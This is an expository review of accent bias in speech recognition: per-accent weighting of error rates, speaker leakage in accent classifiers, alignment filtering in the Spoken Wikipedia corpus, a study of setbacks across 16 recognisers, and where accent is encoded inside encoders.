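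*Accented Speech Recognition With Accent-specific Codebooks* (Prabhu, Jyothi and colleagues, 2023) describes a recogniser trained on about 100 hours of speech in five accents, including 64 hours of American speech, and tested on Common Voice clips in those five accents and nine others. No speaker or sentence appeared in both the training and test data. Word error rates ranged from 13.3% for American speakers to 34.7% for Singaporean speakers. The average depends heavily on how the accents are weighted. The pooled rate over the whole test set was 18.9%, while the simple mean of the 14 accents' rates is 21.5%. With the same error rate for each accent, the pooled rate would have been about 16.6% if the test set had contained the 14 accents in the proportions of Common Voice version 25.0, with equally long clips.

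The same study shows why equal weights can be a problem for small groups. Prabhu and colleagues proposed a method that gives the recogniser a separate set of learned features for each training accent, and it lowered the pooled error from 18.9% to 18.2%. They report improvements of up to 37% on accents in the training data. That figure matches the result for Scottish speakers, where the new method had an error rate of 9.7% and a rival method 15.5%. But the Scottish test data was only about ten minutes long. A per-accent average gives those ten minutes the same weight as the 4.87 hours of American speech, while in the pooled average they are less than 1% of the audio and hardly matter. Readers therefore also need the error rate and number of speakers for each accent.

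### Two accent classifiers

Accent labels also let researchers train an accent classifier, software that guesses a speaker's accent from a recording. It could fill in missing labels or check whether a synthetic voice has the accent a user asked for. How far to trust its guesses depends heavily on how its makers divided the recordings into training and test sets.

In *CommonAccent*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to distinguish 16 English accents in version 7 of Common Voice. The official development and test sets had too few clips of some accents, or none, so the researchers combined all the official sets and divided the clips again, putting at most 100 clips per accent in the new development and test sets. The new split had 93,500 training clips and 1,400 test clips. Because the test set is nearly balanced across accents, overall accuracy is close to the per-accent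 average.

The best classifier, based on the encoder XLSR, identified the correct accent in 97.1% of the test clips. A smaller network, of a type first designed to recognise individual speakers, reached 79.0%. Its accuracy was 89.7% when its training data included copies of the clips at different speeds and with added noise.

These scores may be too high. The official sets keep speakers separate, but combining them undid this, and Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues don't mention separating speakers again or limiting the number of clips per speaker. If someone's clips are in both the training and the test data, a classifier can learn to link that person's voice to their accent label and then recognise the voice instead of the accent. This is easiest for accents with few speakers. Even version 25.0, which is much larger than version 7, has only nine people from the South Atlantic islands.

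Their results for Italian also suggest a problem with how the clips were divided. The classifier for five Italian accents was right on 76.1% of the development clips and 99.0% of the test clips, with about 370 clips in each set. Its accuracy on two random samples of that size would rarely differ by more than about 6 points. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but overfitting normally makes a classifier do worse on new clips. Perhaps the test set contained more speakers from the training set than the development set did.

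Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) were more careful about speakers in *Beyond Controllability*, which studied text-to-speech systems that create a voice from a written description. They needed a classifier to check whether the output had the requested accent, and trained it on version 17 of Common Voice and three smaller corpora. They split each corpus by speaker, with 60% of speakers for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and used at most 150 clips from any one person. During training, they gave more weight to mistakes on the rarer accents to make up for the uneven numbers.

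The table shows the training data and the results on new speakers. The F1 score for a region combines the share of the region's clips that the classifier identifies with the share of the classifier's guesses for that region that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Region | Training clips | Training speakers | F1 on new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 40,000 | 4,350 | 0.881 |
| Britain | 20,000 | 1,410 | 0.825 |
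| South Asia | 16,000 | 1,221 | 0.918 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 14,000 | 548 | 0.873 |
| South Africa | 8,495 | 313 | 0.871 |
| Germany and the Netherlands | 1,799 | 109 | 0.887 |

The mean of the six scores, which counts every region equally, is 0.876, and guessing would give about 0.167. Telling six broad regions apart should be easier than telling 16 accents apart, yet this score is lower than CommonAccent's 97.1%. The two scores come from different measures and data, so they are not directly comparable. But a gap in this direction would be consistent with repeated speakers in CommonAccent, and Fernandes and Choudhary's language identifier also lost about seven points on new voices.

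The classifier did well on German and Dutch accents despite having only 109 people to learn from, but 75 of them were speaking in the European Parliament, and no other region in the training data had recordings from there. The classifier may therefore have learned partly what the Parliament's microphones sound like, which keeping speakers apart does not prevent. Lin, Dong and colleagues then used it on seven text-to-speech systems, and when they asked for a Germanic accent, six did worse than chance. They concluded that the systems fail to produce the accent, which is plausible, since the systems also did badly on several other accents. But a synthetic voice with a perfect German accent might also fail if it does not sound like a Parliament recording. Testing the classifier on German speakers recorded elsewhere would help settle this.

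## Spoken Wikipedia: a few hundred readers and long recordings

In the Spoken Wikipedia project, volunteers record themselves reading Wikipedia articles aloud for people who cannot see the text or are busy with something else, such as driving. They have contributed in about 30 languages. Baumann, Köhn and Hennig turned the three largest collections into a speech corpus, described in *The Spoken Wikipedia Corpus Collection* (2018). The corpus has far fewer speakers than Common Voice, but each recorded much more. A Common Voice clip lasts about five seconds, while the German articles average 23 minutes (386 hours over 1,014 articles).

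| | English | German | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 1,339 | 1,014 | 3,171 |
| Identified speakers | 465 | 350 | 145 |
| Hours of audio | 395 | 386 | 224 |
| Hours of speech, without silence | 364 | 360 | 204 |
| Hours of speech matched to the text | 182 | 249 | 79 |
| Share of speech matched | 50% | 69% | 39% |

Most developers can use only the speech that software has matched to the text, which is half of the English and 69% of the German. The mix of speakers in the corpus therefore depends on who volunteered and whose speech the software could match.

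### The readers

When volunteers upload a recording, they can describe themselves and their equipment in free text. Some mention their dialect or sex there, and others do so on their user pages. Baumann and colleagues stored all of these entries but did not interpret them, because contributors follow few conventions. The corpus therefore has no accent categories, but it has only 465 English readers, so a researcher could sort the entries by hand.

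The amount of speech varies widely between readers. In German, the median reader recorded 13 minutes, and half recorded between 8 and 40 minutes. The average is 54 minutes because a few people recorded far more. One name accounts for up to 60 hours, about 16% of the German audio. Baumann and colleagues had not checked whether this person also edited other people's recordings and uploaded them under the same name, so the 60 hours may contain several voices.

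Most of the German readers are men. Kath, Stone and colleagues (2022) counted 267 men, 36 women and 34 people of unstated sex in *CARInA*, a corpus derived from the German recordings. The women's error rate would therefore depend on a few dozen people, and dividing them by dialect would leave few or no women in some groups.

The number of readers is uncertain. The project's page, *The Spoken Wikipedia Corpora*, lists 395 English and 339 German speakers for the same hours of audio. Readers write their names in different ways, and Baumann and colleagues merged similar spellings automatically, which may explain some of the difference. A speaker-disjoint split can fail if someone appears under two names. Another 38 hours of the German audio have no speaker information at all.

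### Matching the audio to the text

A volunteer's recording rarely matches the article exactly. Readers skip tables and footnotes, read formulas in unpredictable ways, and usually begin with a licence statement that is not in the article. Baumann and colleagues removed the parts that people seldom read, added the likely wording of the licence statement, and wrote out numbers and abbreviations as words. They then used a method called SailAlign, which treats alignment as repeated speech recognition:

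1. The software builds a language model from the article, so that the recogniser expects the article's words in roughly their order.
2. The recogniser transcribes the whole recording and notes the time of each word.
3. Wherever five or more words in a row match the article, the software keeps them as a landmark.
4. It repeats the process on each stretch between landmarks, with a language model built only from the text of that stretch, and stops when it finds no new landmarks.

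Any word the software has not matched by then stays without a time. Baumann and colleagues chose not to guess the missing times, even for a single word between two matched ones, because such words had often been written out wrongly. They checked the result by hand on one German article of 859 words. Half of the word boundaries were within 40 milliseconds of the hand-marked ones, and 90% were within 150. That article was easier than most, with 97.5% of its words matched, and a check of one article can't measure differences between readers.

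The five-word rule can turn a moderate difference in recognition into a large one. If the recogniser gets 90% of one reader's words right and 70% of another's, and its errors are independent, it gets a given run of five words right 59% of the time for the first reader (0.9^5) and 17% of the time for the second (0.7^5). Later rounds should narrow this gap because the recogniser has fewer words to choose from, but a reader whose speech produces no landmarks doesn't reach those rounds.

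### Why half of the English speech is missing

Baumann and colleagues aligned the English recordings with ready-made acoustic models for US English, the part of a recogniser that links audio to speech sounds. They note that the corpus contains many English dialects as well as non-native speech, so the software may have dropped readers with other accents. They offer two other explanations for the low English figure.

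First, the aligner often missed short words, such as "the", "of" and the "'s" in "it's", because it was matching against their full forms and people pronounce them in reduced ones. The figures for complete sentences in the first version of the corpus support this. *Mining the Spoken Wikipedia for Speech Data and Beyond* (Köhn, Stegen and Baumann, 2016) reports that complete sentences made up 9% of the English audio and 24% of the German. When sentences missing some words were included, English was ahead, at 64% against 54%.

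Short words probably do not account for all of the missing speech, however. In the later version, 182 hours of English speech and 2.9 million words of text have no match. Even if people had read out all of those words, each would have lasted 0.23 seconds on average, about twice as long as a quick "the". Some longer words or passages must be missing too, unless much of the 182 hours is pauses that the silence filter let through.

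The second explanation is that they did not retrain the English models. For German, they started with a model from Voxforge, a project that collects free speech recordings. That model aligned only 68 hours. They trained a new model on that speech and aligned everything again, and after four rounds they had 249 hours. One round of retraining raised Dutch from 21 to 79 hours. Retraining might well have closed the gap between English and German. Without retraining, the US English models matched 50% of the speech, compared with 19% for the first German model, so the US models do not seem a bad fit for the readers as a whole.

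In the German data, Baumann and colleagues name Swiss German accents as a cause of failure, most likely because the acoustic models did not fit them. They also suggest dialect, poor recording conditions and heavy audio compression as possible reasons why a few readers had much less of their speech aligned. They did not compare groups of English readers, so it is unclear whether the models fit some of those readers worse than others.

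### How to test for an effect of accent

A researcher would first have to label the English readers' accents, from their own descriptions or by listening, and then calculate how much of each reader's speech the software had matched. A lower share for Indian readers than for American ones would not be enough to show that accent caused the difference, because the Indian readers might have had worse microphones, paused more, or chosen articles full of formulas.

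In *FuseAlign*, Vaidya, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested six aligners on 73 clips, 16 of them with non-American accents. Five of the six misplaced a larger share of words by over 300 milliseconds on the non-American clips than on the rest, and the sixth misplaced the same share on both. But three of the six had a lower average error on the non-American clips. They draw no conclusion about accent, since the two groups of clips also came from different sources and recording conditions.

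It would be better to align the same English recordings and texts twice, once with the US models and once with models trained on many accents, to see whether the broader models help some readers more than others. Suppose the US models match 55% of the American readers' speech and 35% of the Indian readers'. If the broader models raise these figures to 70% and 50%, they are simply better for both groups. If they raise them to 70% and 68%, the US models' narrow training data probably caused most of the original gap.

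Suitable alignment models now exist. The first English models for the Montreal Forced Aligner, a widely used tool, were trained on LibriSpeech, which has about 2,400 speakers. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, report that the current English models were trained on 72,000 speakers, including some from Britain, India and Nigeria and some L2 speakers. However, the aligner assigns a time to every word, even if the reader skipped it. The researcher would need to combine it with a confidence score or use an aligner that can reject words.

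A third option is to have people with different accents read the same text. Williams, Foulkes and Hughes took an aligner trained on L1 American English and tested it on 45 speakers of nine L2 varieties from the Speech Accent Archive, where everyone reads the same paragraph. This removes differences in wording, but not in microphones. The Spoken Wikipedia offers almost no such comparisons. Baumann and colleagues found only twelve German articles that had been read twice, half of them by the same person both times.

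### Later filters on the German recordings

Other researchers have cut the German recordings down further, using very different rules. In *Open Source Automatic Speech Recognition for German* (2018), Milde and Köhn compared two ways of choosing training clips. The conservative rule dropped a clip if more than 20% of it was unmatched, if its first or last word was unmatched, or if it contained a long pause. The minimal rule kept any clip with at least 65% of its words matched. In *CTC-Segmentation of Large Corpora for German End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2020), Kürzinger, Winkelbauer and colleagues found that some of the resulting transcripts lacked their first words. They realigned the recordings with a neural recogniser and discarded clips with a low confidence score.

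| Selection from the German recordings | Rule | Hours | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milde and Köhn, minimal | 65% of words matched | 285 | 363 |
| Milde and Köhn, conservative | strict limits on unmatched words and pauses | 141 | 363 |
| Kürzinger and colleagues | confidence above a threshold | 210 | 363 |
| Kath and colleagues | start and end of each sentence found | 194 | 327 |
| Kath and colleagues, stricter version | every sound in the sentence aligned | 124 | not stated |

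Filtering removes up to half of the hours but hardly changes the number of speakers, so a speaker count cannot show whether some people were left with only a few sentences. Testers would need to know what share of each person's speech was removed and, ideally, that person's accent.

Kath and colleagues list "strong dialects", along with low audio quality and mislabelled files, among the reasons why sentences could not be fully aligned. They call the selection beneficial because it leads to "more representative, standard German utterances". That suits their purpose, which includes measuring the typical vowels of standard German. But a developer who used the same sentences to test a recogniser for all German speakers would overestimate its accuracy, because the alignment software had already removed many of the speakers it handled worst. LibriSpeech's makers, by contrast, sorted readers into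 "clean" and "other" by error rate but kept and labelled both groups.

Vaidya and colleagues measured a similar effect for aligners. Gentle, which rejects words it cannot find, misplaced 2.1% of all words by more than 300 milliseconds, and 1.5% of the words it placed.

Strict filters are not always better for training either. Milde and Köhn's recogniser got 21.4% of words wrong on new speakers when they trained it with the minimal selection and 22.2% with the conservative one, although the minimal selection probably contains more transcription errors. They had also removed clips that a recogniser could not match to their transcripts. This reduced the minimally filtered training data, which included a second corpus, from 412 to 375 hours.

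Another approach is to adapt the aligner to the speakers. The *Swiss Parliaments Corpus* (2020) does this for debates from the parliament of the canton of Bern, in which the speech is Swiss German and the text is Standard German. The corpus was built for the dialect, so the dialect could not be treated as noise. The alignment uses a German recogniser and a filter tuned to this combination, with a quality score that lets users choose between a larger corpus and a cleaner one.

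### Which tests the corpus suits

The Spoken Wikipedia is useful for testing systems on long factual readings. Its German articles include 152 minutes on the city of Ingolstadt and 22 minutes on number theory, so testers can check whether a system handles technical terms and names, and whether it performs worse as a recording goes on. LibriSpeech's test clips are too short for testing this decline, and its books are mostly old.

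The uneven contributions are easy to correct. About three-quarters of the German readers recorded at least 8 minutes, the maximum per speaker in LibriSpeech's test-clean. Taking 8 minutes from each of them would give a test set of about 260 people and 35 hours, compared with 40 people in test-clean. Choosing the 8 minutes before alignment and correcting the transcript by hand, using the article as a first draft, would avoid the filtering problem. Most of the speakers would still be men.

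The corpus does not represent conversation well. Milde and Köhn trained a recogniser on the Spoken Wikipedia and another corpus of read German. It got 16.5% of words wrong on read sentences and 38.2% on conversations in which people arranged appointments. Much of the gap came from vocabulary, since the error rate on the conversations fell to 20.0% when they limited the recogniser to words that occur in them. A recogniser trained on such conversations had reached an error rate of 12.5%.

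The corpus is also risky as a source of bona fide speech for testing detectors of synthetic speech. Baumann and colleagues found that some of the English articles use synthetic voices. Unless the tester removes these recordings first, a detector that correctly flags one would appear to have produced a false positive.

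## Sixteen speech recognisers tested on accented English

Much of today's research on unequal speech recognition refers back to *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The study ran clips of American interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, after matching the two groups by age, gender and clip length. On average the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five had a large gap. Vocabulary and grammar don't seem to explain it, because the Black speakers' words were easier for three public language models to predict. When speakers from both groups said the same short phrases, the error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers, which suggests the gap comes from pronunciation and rhythm. All the white speakers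 lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so part of the gap could be regional. But clips with more features of African American English had more errors, and the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, who used few of these features, had error rates close to those of the white speakers.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 to see whether larger systems with more training data close the gaps between accents without any special effort. The corpora they used were built for comparing accents and differ in what they hold constant.

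### Corpora for comparing accents

| Corpus | What people do | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | Read one 69-word paragraph | Over 3,000 people with 392 native languages |
| L2-ARCTIC | Read about 1,130 sentences; most also retell a picture story | 24 L2 speakers with six first languages |
| ALLSSTAR | Read 120 sentences and three longer passages | 102 L2 speakers with 21 first languages, and 26 L1 speakers |
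| OpenSLR-83 | Read sentences | Speakers from six regions of Britain and Ireland |
| EdAcc | Talk to a friend on a video call | Speakers with 51 first languages |

The paragraph in the *Speech Accent Archive* begins "Please call Stella" and goes on to a shopping list. According to Weinberger (2015), it contains practically all the sounds of English, and speakers sit in a quiet room, 8 to 10 inches from the microphone. Everyone reads the same words, which rules out differences in vocabulary. But no word in the paragraph begins with "v", so it can't show whether a recogniser confuses "vest" with "west" when a speaker merges the two sounds. Many researchers made the recordings, using different equipment. The text has been public for years, so some recognisers may have learned it.

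L2-ARCTIC has fewer speakers but much more speech from each, with 27.1 hours from 24 people, according to the documentation from Texas A&M University. It includes two male and two female native speakers of each of Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. They read the same sentences as the native English speakers in an older corpus, CMU ARCTIC, so a tester can compare the two groups sentence by sentence. In 3,599 of the clips, annotators also marked 14,098 sounds that the speaker had replaced with another, 3,420 missing sounds and 1,092 extra ones. That is about five departures from standard American pronunciation in a typical nine-word sentence. A tester can use these labels to check which departures lead a recogniser to the wrong word. But with four speakers per language, it is hard to tell the effects of an accent from those of the speakers' individual habits.

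ALLSSTAR, from Northwestern University, lets a tester vary the text while keeping the speaker the same. Its student volunteers read passages from *The Little Prince* and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and short sentences from a hearing test. OpenSLR-83 covers regional rather than foreign accents, with speakers from Ireland, Scotland, Wales, the Midlands, and the north and south of England.

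EdAcc is the only one of the five that consists mainly of conversation. Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues collected almost 40 hours of video calls between people who already knew each other for *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, and asked them about their languages, where they had lived and how they would describe their accents. Whisper got 19.7% of words wrong on the test calls, compared with 2.7% on LibriSpeech's test-clean. Much of that difference probably comes from the style of speech. Comparing each speaker's call with their reading of the Stella paragraph, recorded before the call, could help test this.

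Both voices in an EdAcc call share one audio channel, so Sanabria and colleagues calculated one error rate per call. They compared accents only on calls where both friends spoke the same L1 variety, and all the recognisers did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English. Metzger and colleagues didn't use EdAcc, and nearly all their results are for people reading aloud.

### The gap between the standard accent and the worst one

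Metzger and colleagues started from 39 collections of accented speech. They dropped those that lacked accent labels or L1 speakers, those with too many noisy recordings, and those whose owners had not yet granted access. This left the first four corpora in the table. They treated the read and spontaneous parts of L2-ARCTIC as two test sets and the ALLSSTAR readings as four, which made eight test sets across the four corpora. No developer had evaluated any of the 16 systems on these corpora. The systems came from Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, Nvidia and Google, and included three versions of Whisper.

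For each test set, they calculated every system's word error rate on each accent. They then subtracted the error rate on the standard accent from the rate on the accent with the highest average. The standard accent was Southern British English for OpenSLR-83 and Mainstream US English for the rest. The average gap over the 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers in OpenSLR-83, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

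To find out whether the gap was closing, they calculated the correlation between the systems' rankings by release date and by size of gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that each new system had a smaller gap than the one before. Only two test sets had a statistically significant decline: OpenSLR-83 (−0.75) and the read part of L2-ARCTIC (−0.60). But on L2-ARCTIC, the system that handled Vietnamese speakers best still had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR-83, the gap widened again over the last few releases, and for Meta's Omnilingual, the newest system, it was back at the average for the whole period.

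### Measuring setbacks

Progress was uneven because some new systems did worse than older ones. Metzger and colleagues measured these setbacks with what they call Mean Degradation. For each pair of systems in which *i* came out after *j*, they calculated the change in word error rate (WER) on a given accent:

d(j→i) = WER(i) − WER(j)

They kept only the positive values, where the newer system was worse, and averaged them:

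Mean Degradation = (sum of all positive d) / (number of positive d)

An invented example with four systems shows how it works:

| Accent | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | Mean Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% | 18% | 10% | 6 points |
| B | 5% | 4% | 6% | 3% | 1.5 points |

For accent A, the only setback is 6 points, from system 2 to system 3. For accent B, system 3 is one point worse than system 1 and two points worse than system 2, so the mean setback is 1.5 points.

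The measure ignores improvements, so it does not reflect that accent A's error rate in the example fell by half overall. It also counts setbacks in percentage points, so they tend to be larger for accents with more errors to begin with, even when error rates rise by the same proportion. Between systems 2 and 3, the error rate rose by half for both accents.

These are the results for the real systems, in percentage points:

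| Test set | Accent with most errors | Mean Degradation, that accent | Mean Degradation, standard accent | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 | yes |
| L2-ARCTIC, spontaneous | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 | yes |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 | no |
| OpenSLR-83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 | no |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 | yes |
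| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 | yes |
| ALLSSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore (a language of Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 | yes |
| ALLSSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 | yes |

The largest single setback was for Nkore speakers on the second sentence list, where Meta's MMS did 65 points worse than OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, released five months earlier in December 2022. MMS was also 45 points worse on the first list. Its transcripts contain many strings that are not words, such as "hapdiner" where a Vietnamese speaker had said "have dinner".

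Newer, more accurate systems also did worse than older ones on some accents. Metzger and colleagues describe Nvidia's Canary as the top multilingual system on the Open ASR Leaderboard, with an error rate of about 5%. On Nkore speakers, it was 6.7 points worse than the first Whisper on one test set and 10.1 points worse than Whisper large-v2 on another. It transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty".

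### How much the results can support

Metzger and colleagues chose the accent with the most errors after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gap. If 21 groups of five speakers all had the same true error rate, and individual speakers varied around it with a standard deviation of 6 points, the group averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points (6/√5). The highest average would typically be about 5 points above the true rate. A tester who picked that group would report a gap of about 5 points even though no accent was harder than any other. ALLSSTAR has about 21 groups, with an average of five L2 speakers each.

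This kind of luck is unlikely to produce a 26-point gap, however. The same accents also came out worst in corpora with different speakers, Vietnamese in both L2-ARCTIC and ALLSSTAR and Korean in both L2-ARCTIC and the Speech Accent Archive. So there is good evidence that recognisers do much worse on some accents than on Mainstream US English. It is less certain which accent is hardest, because three different accents came out worst among the same ALLSSTAR volunteers, depending on what they read. A tester could keep luck from inflating the gap by picking the worst accent with half of the speakers and measuring the gap on the other half.

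Several groups are very small. In the spontaneous part of L2-ARCTIC, at most four people represent Korean, with little more than a minute of speech each on average. The corpus has no L1 speakers telling the story, so the "Mainstream US English" result for that test set comes from a recording by one of the researchers. In OpenSLR-83, the Irish result comes from 50 clips, all from men, while the other accents have 100 clips each, half of them from women. Metzger and colleagues tested for significance by resampling the error rates, but they don't mention resampling whole speakers, so the test may make the differences look more certain than they are.

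The 65-point setback comes from comparing Whisper with MMS, which are different companies' systems built for different purposes, not successive versions of one product. Meta built MMS to recognise over 1,000 languages, and its developers reported that Whisper did better on some standard English tests. Metzger and colleagues defend such comparisons because the field ranks systems by a single number, whoever made them. That is reasonable for a customer who assumes that a newer system can safely replace an older one, but it doesn't show that developers let recognition of accented speech get worse between versions of their own systems. Comparing only successive versions of Whisper, or Meta's MMS with its later Omnilingual, would test that better.

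The two differences that were not significant also matter more than "two out of eight" suggests. The Speech Accent Archive has the largest groups of any test set, with at least 20 speakers per accent, and there Mean Degradation was almost the same for Korean and US speakers. Metzger and colleagues explain that the first Whisper did unusually badly on the US speakers in this corpus, while earlier systems had already done badly on the Korean speakers. A system that already does badly on an accent has less room to get worse, so Mean Degradation can be low for an accent that recognisers never handled well.

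In OpenSLR-83, Southern British English, the standard accent, had the second-largest Mean Degradation of the six accents, larger than that of the Scottish, Welsh, Midlands or northern English accents. The eight test sets are not all independent, since four share the ALLSSTAR speakers and two share the L2-ARCTIC speakers.

The lack of a downward trend is also weak evidence. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about −0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a slow or uneven decline. The results show that large gaps remained in systems from 2025 and that a later release date did not guarantee a smaller gap, but they don't show that gaps never close.

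### What developers chose to test

Metzger and colleagues also examined the developers' reports introducing these systems, which contain 61 evaluations on English or partly English speech. Only 12 of these evaluations used a corpus designed to include a range of accents, and the reports on WavLM, MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual had none. The count depends somewhat on definitions. It leaves out Whisper's evaluation on the Corpus of Regional African American Language, presumably because that corpus covers only one variety, and including it would make 13. But an evaluation can count towards the 12 even if the developers published only a pooled average. MMS's test on Common Voice does not count because its developers averaged over the whole multilingual corpus, where audits have found that American is the most common English accent.

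The researchers see these choices as an unwritten language policy. Developers check Mainstream US English every time, so they notice if a new system handles it worse, but they rarely notice when it gets worse on Nkore or Vietnamese accents. This explanation is plausible, and Meta's reports on MMS and Omnilingual, two systems with some of the most prominent setbacks, included no accent tests. But Canary's developers used accent-diverse corpora in three of their nine evaluations, and it still had setbacks on Nkore speakers. Those three corpora contain meetings and financial calls, and may include few speakers with accents like theirs. Testing the explanation properly would require many more systems, or a developer who added accent tests partway through a project.

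Word error rates also don't measure the work people do to avoid errors. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and along the Gulf Coast, all of whom regularly used voice technology. Most said they had to keep adjusting to make it work, for example by over-articulating or switching to a more standard variety. Some blamed themselves for the failures even though they knew nobody had designed the systems for them. If a developer tests a recogniser on recordings of its own users, the error rate will therefore be lower than if those users spoke as they do at home. Such recordings will also leave out people who gave up on the technology, as this survey did.

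### Where accent sits inside a recogniser

A recogniser's encoder processes a recording in a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. Researchers can find out what information a layer contains with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the speaker's accent, from that layer's numbers alone. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the layer contains that information in some form, although the recogniser may not use it.

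Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, probed 24 encoders with more than 50,000 clips from seven corpora, including L2-ARCTIC, ALLSSTAR and the Speech Accent Archive. Seventeen were Transformers, whose layers relate each moment of a recording to all the others. Seven were Conformers, whose layers also have a step for relating neighbouring moments. On average, probes predicted accent best 35% of the way through the Conformers and 57% of the way through the Transformers. Roll and colleagues conclude that the architecture largely determines where accent appears.

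Roll and colleagues' figures for individual models suggest a different explanation. Twelve of the 17 Transformers are versions of Whisper, and in those the best layer for accent is on average 67% of the way through. In the other five it is at 34%, almost the same as in the Conformers. The main divide for accent therefore seems to be between Whisper and the other models. They do suggest that Whisper keeps information about speakers for longer because its developers trained it on several tasks at once, including translation.

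This would also reconcile two studies that seem to disagree about where in a model accent is represented. Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, probed a wav2vec 2.0 model and found accent easiest to predict in the early layers, with the best result at layer 3 of 12. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, found that the middle and late layers of Qwen2-Audio, which has a Whisper-style encoder, were the most sensitive to accent. The studies used different methods, so the layer positions are only roughly comparable.

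| Encoder | Study | Where accent stands out most |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, base | Parekh | 25% of the way through |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | Roll and colleagues | 28% |
| Conformers, mean of 7 | Roll and colleagues | 35% |
| Whisper, mean of 12 versions | Roll and colleagues | 67% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sun and colleagues | a first peak about halfway, then the highest values from about 65% onwards |

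Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that speech recognisers often retain accent information in their last layers. In Whisper, Parakeet and Canary, L2 speakers' clips remained separate from those of L1 speakers even in deep layers, and the separation tended to be larger the less the speaker's first language resembled English.

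Error rates also rose with this distance between a speaker's first language and English. For Whisper small, the expected error rate was about 50% higher for the most distant first languages than for English, assuming that distance ran from 0 to 1, as in the study's other calculations. Distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation, depending on the corpus and system. In Fair-speech, error rates fell as distance increased. Its L2 speakers all lived in the United States, and four listeners could distinguish them from L1 speakers only 59% of the time, so many of them may have had little or no audible accent.

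In Canary's encoder, the clips of speakers with distant first languages also lay far from those of L1 speakers, but this distance predicted the error rate less well than in the other systems. A recogniser may therefore be able to encode accent and still transcribe the words correctly. Accent information can be more of a problem for a classifier, because a developer who adds an output layer to such an encoder gives the new classifier access to the speaker's accent, whether or not accent is relevant to the task.

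In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied a feature of African American English in which speakers often drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tess". Many other English speakers do this too, but the pattern differs between dialects. The study used 6,760 words from interviews in Washington, DC and Detroit, about half of them with the consonant and half without. Probes could distinguish the two forms with high accuracy for speakers who were not in the training data.

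In a second test, Mojarad and Tang checked whether the encoder keeps a trace of the missing consonant. If a speaker drops the last sound of both "went" and "wend", the two words end in the same "n". They trained a probe on the "n" alone, taken from words in which speakers had dropped a "t" or a "d", and tested it on words in which speakers had pronounced the whole cluster. The probe could still tell the "t" words from the "d" words to some extent, so the encoder's representation of the "n" must contain some information about the consonant that should follow. Part of that information could come from the surrounding words, because the encoder processed the whole utterance. An earlier study had found that dropped consonants raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate only slightly, so they account for only a small part of the gap that Koenecke and colleagues measured.

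### Changing the accent inside the encoder

Probes show that accent information is present, but to find out whether it affects the transcript, researchers have to change it. Sun and colleagues took recordings of the same sentences by standard and accented speakers and, for each layer, calculated the average of the encoder's numbers for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction from the accent towards the standard:

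direction = average(standard speakers) − average(accented speakers)

While the system transcribed new accented speakers, they added a multiple of this direction to one layer only. Doing this in the middle layers (15 to 19 of 32) lowered the word error rate for all eight accents. The rate fell by at most about 5 points for speakers of Hindi, Arabic and Spanish, and by more for L1 accents such as Scottish and Irish. Changes to the early layers had little effect, and changes to the last layers often made the transcripts much worse.

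The added direction cut the error rate for Scottish speakers from 26.7% to 6.8%. Retraining a small part of the system on 197 pairs of Scottish and standard recordings cut it only to 9.3%. With about 800 pairs, which were available for Hindi, Arabic and Spanish accents, retraining worked better than the added direction.

The size of these improvements is uncertain. Sun and colleagues built their test sets so that the system had made errors on half of the clips, which makes the starting error rate higher than in normal use. They also used the same clips to compare layers and strengths and to report the final results, so the best combination probably did well partly by chance. But the speakers and sentences were different from those used to calculate the direction, and the middle layers worked best for both L1 and L2 accents, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

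Parekh tried to widen the gap instead. He took 100 Common Voice clips for each of seven accents and found the directions in layer 3 that best distinguished the accents. He then added noise too faint to hear, calculated to cause transcription errors while pushing the encoder's activations along those directions. The gap in error rate between Indian English, the highest, and US English, the lowest, grew from 21.3 to 31.8 points.

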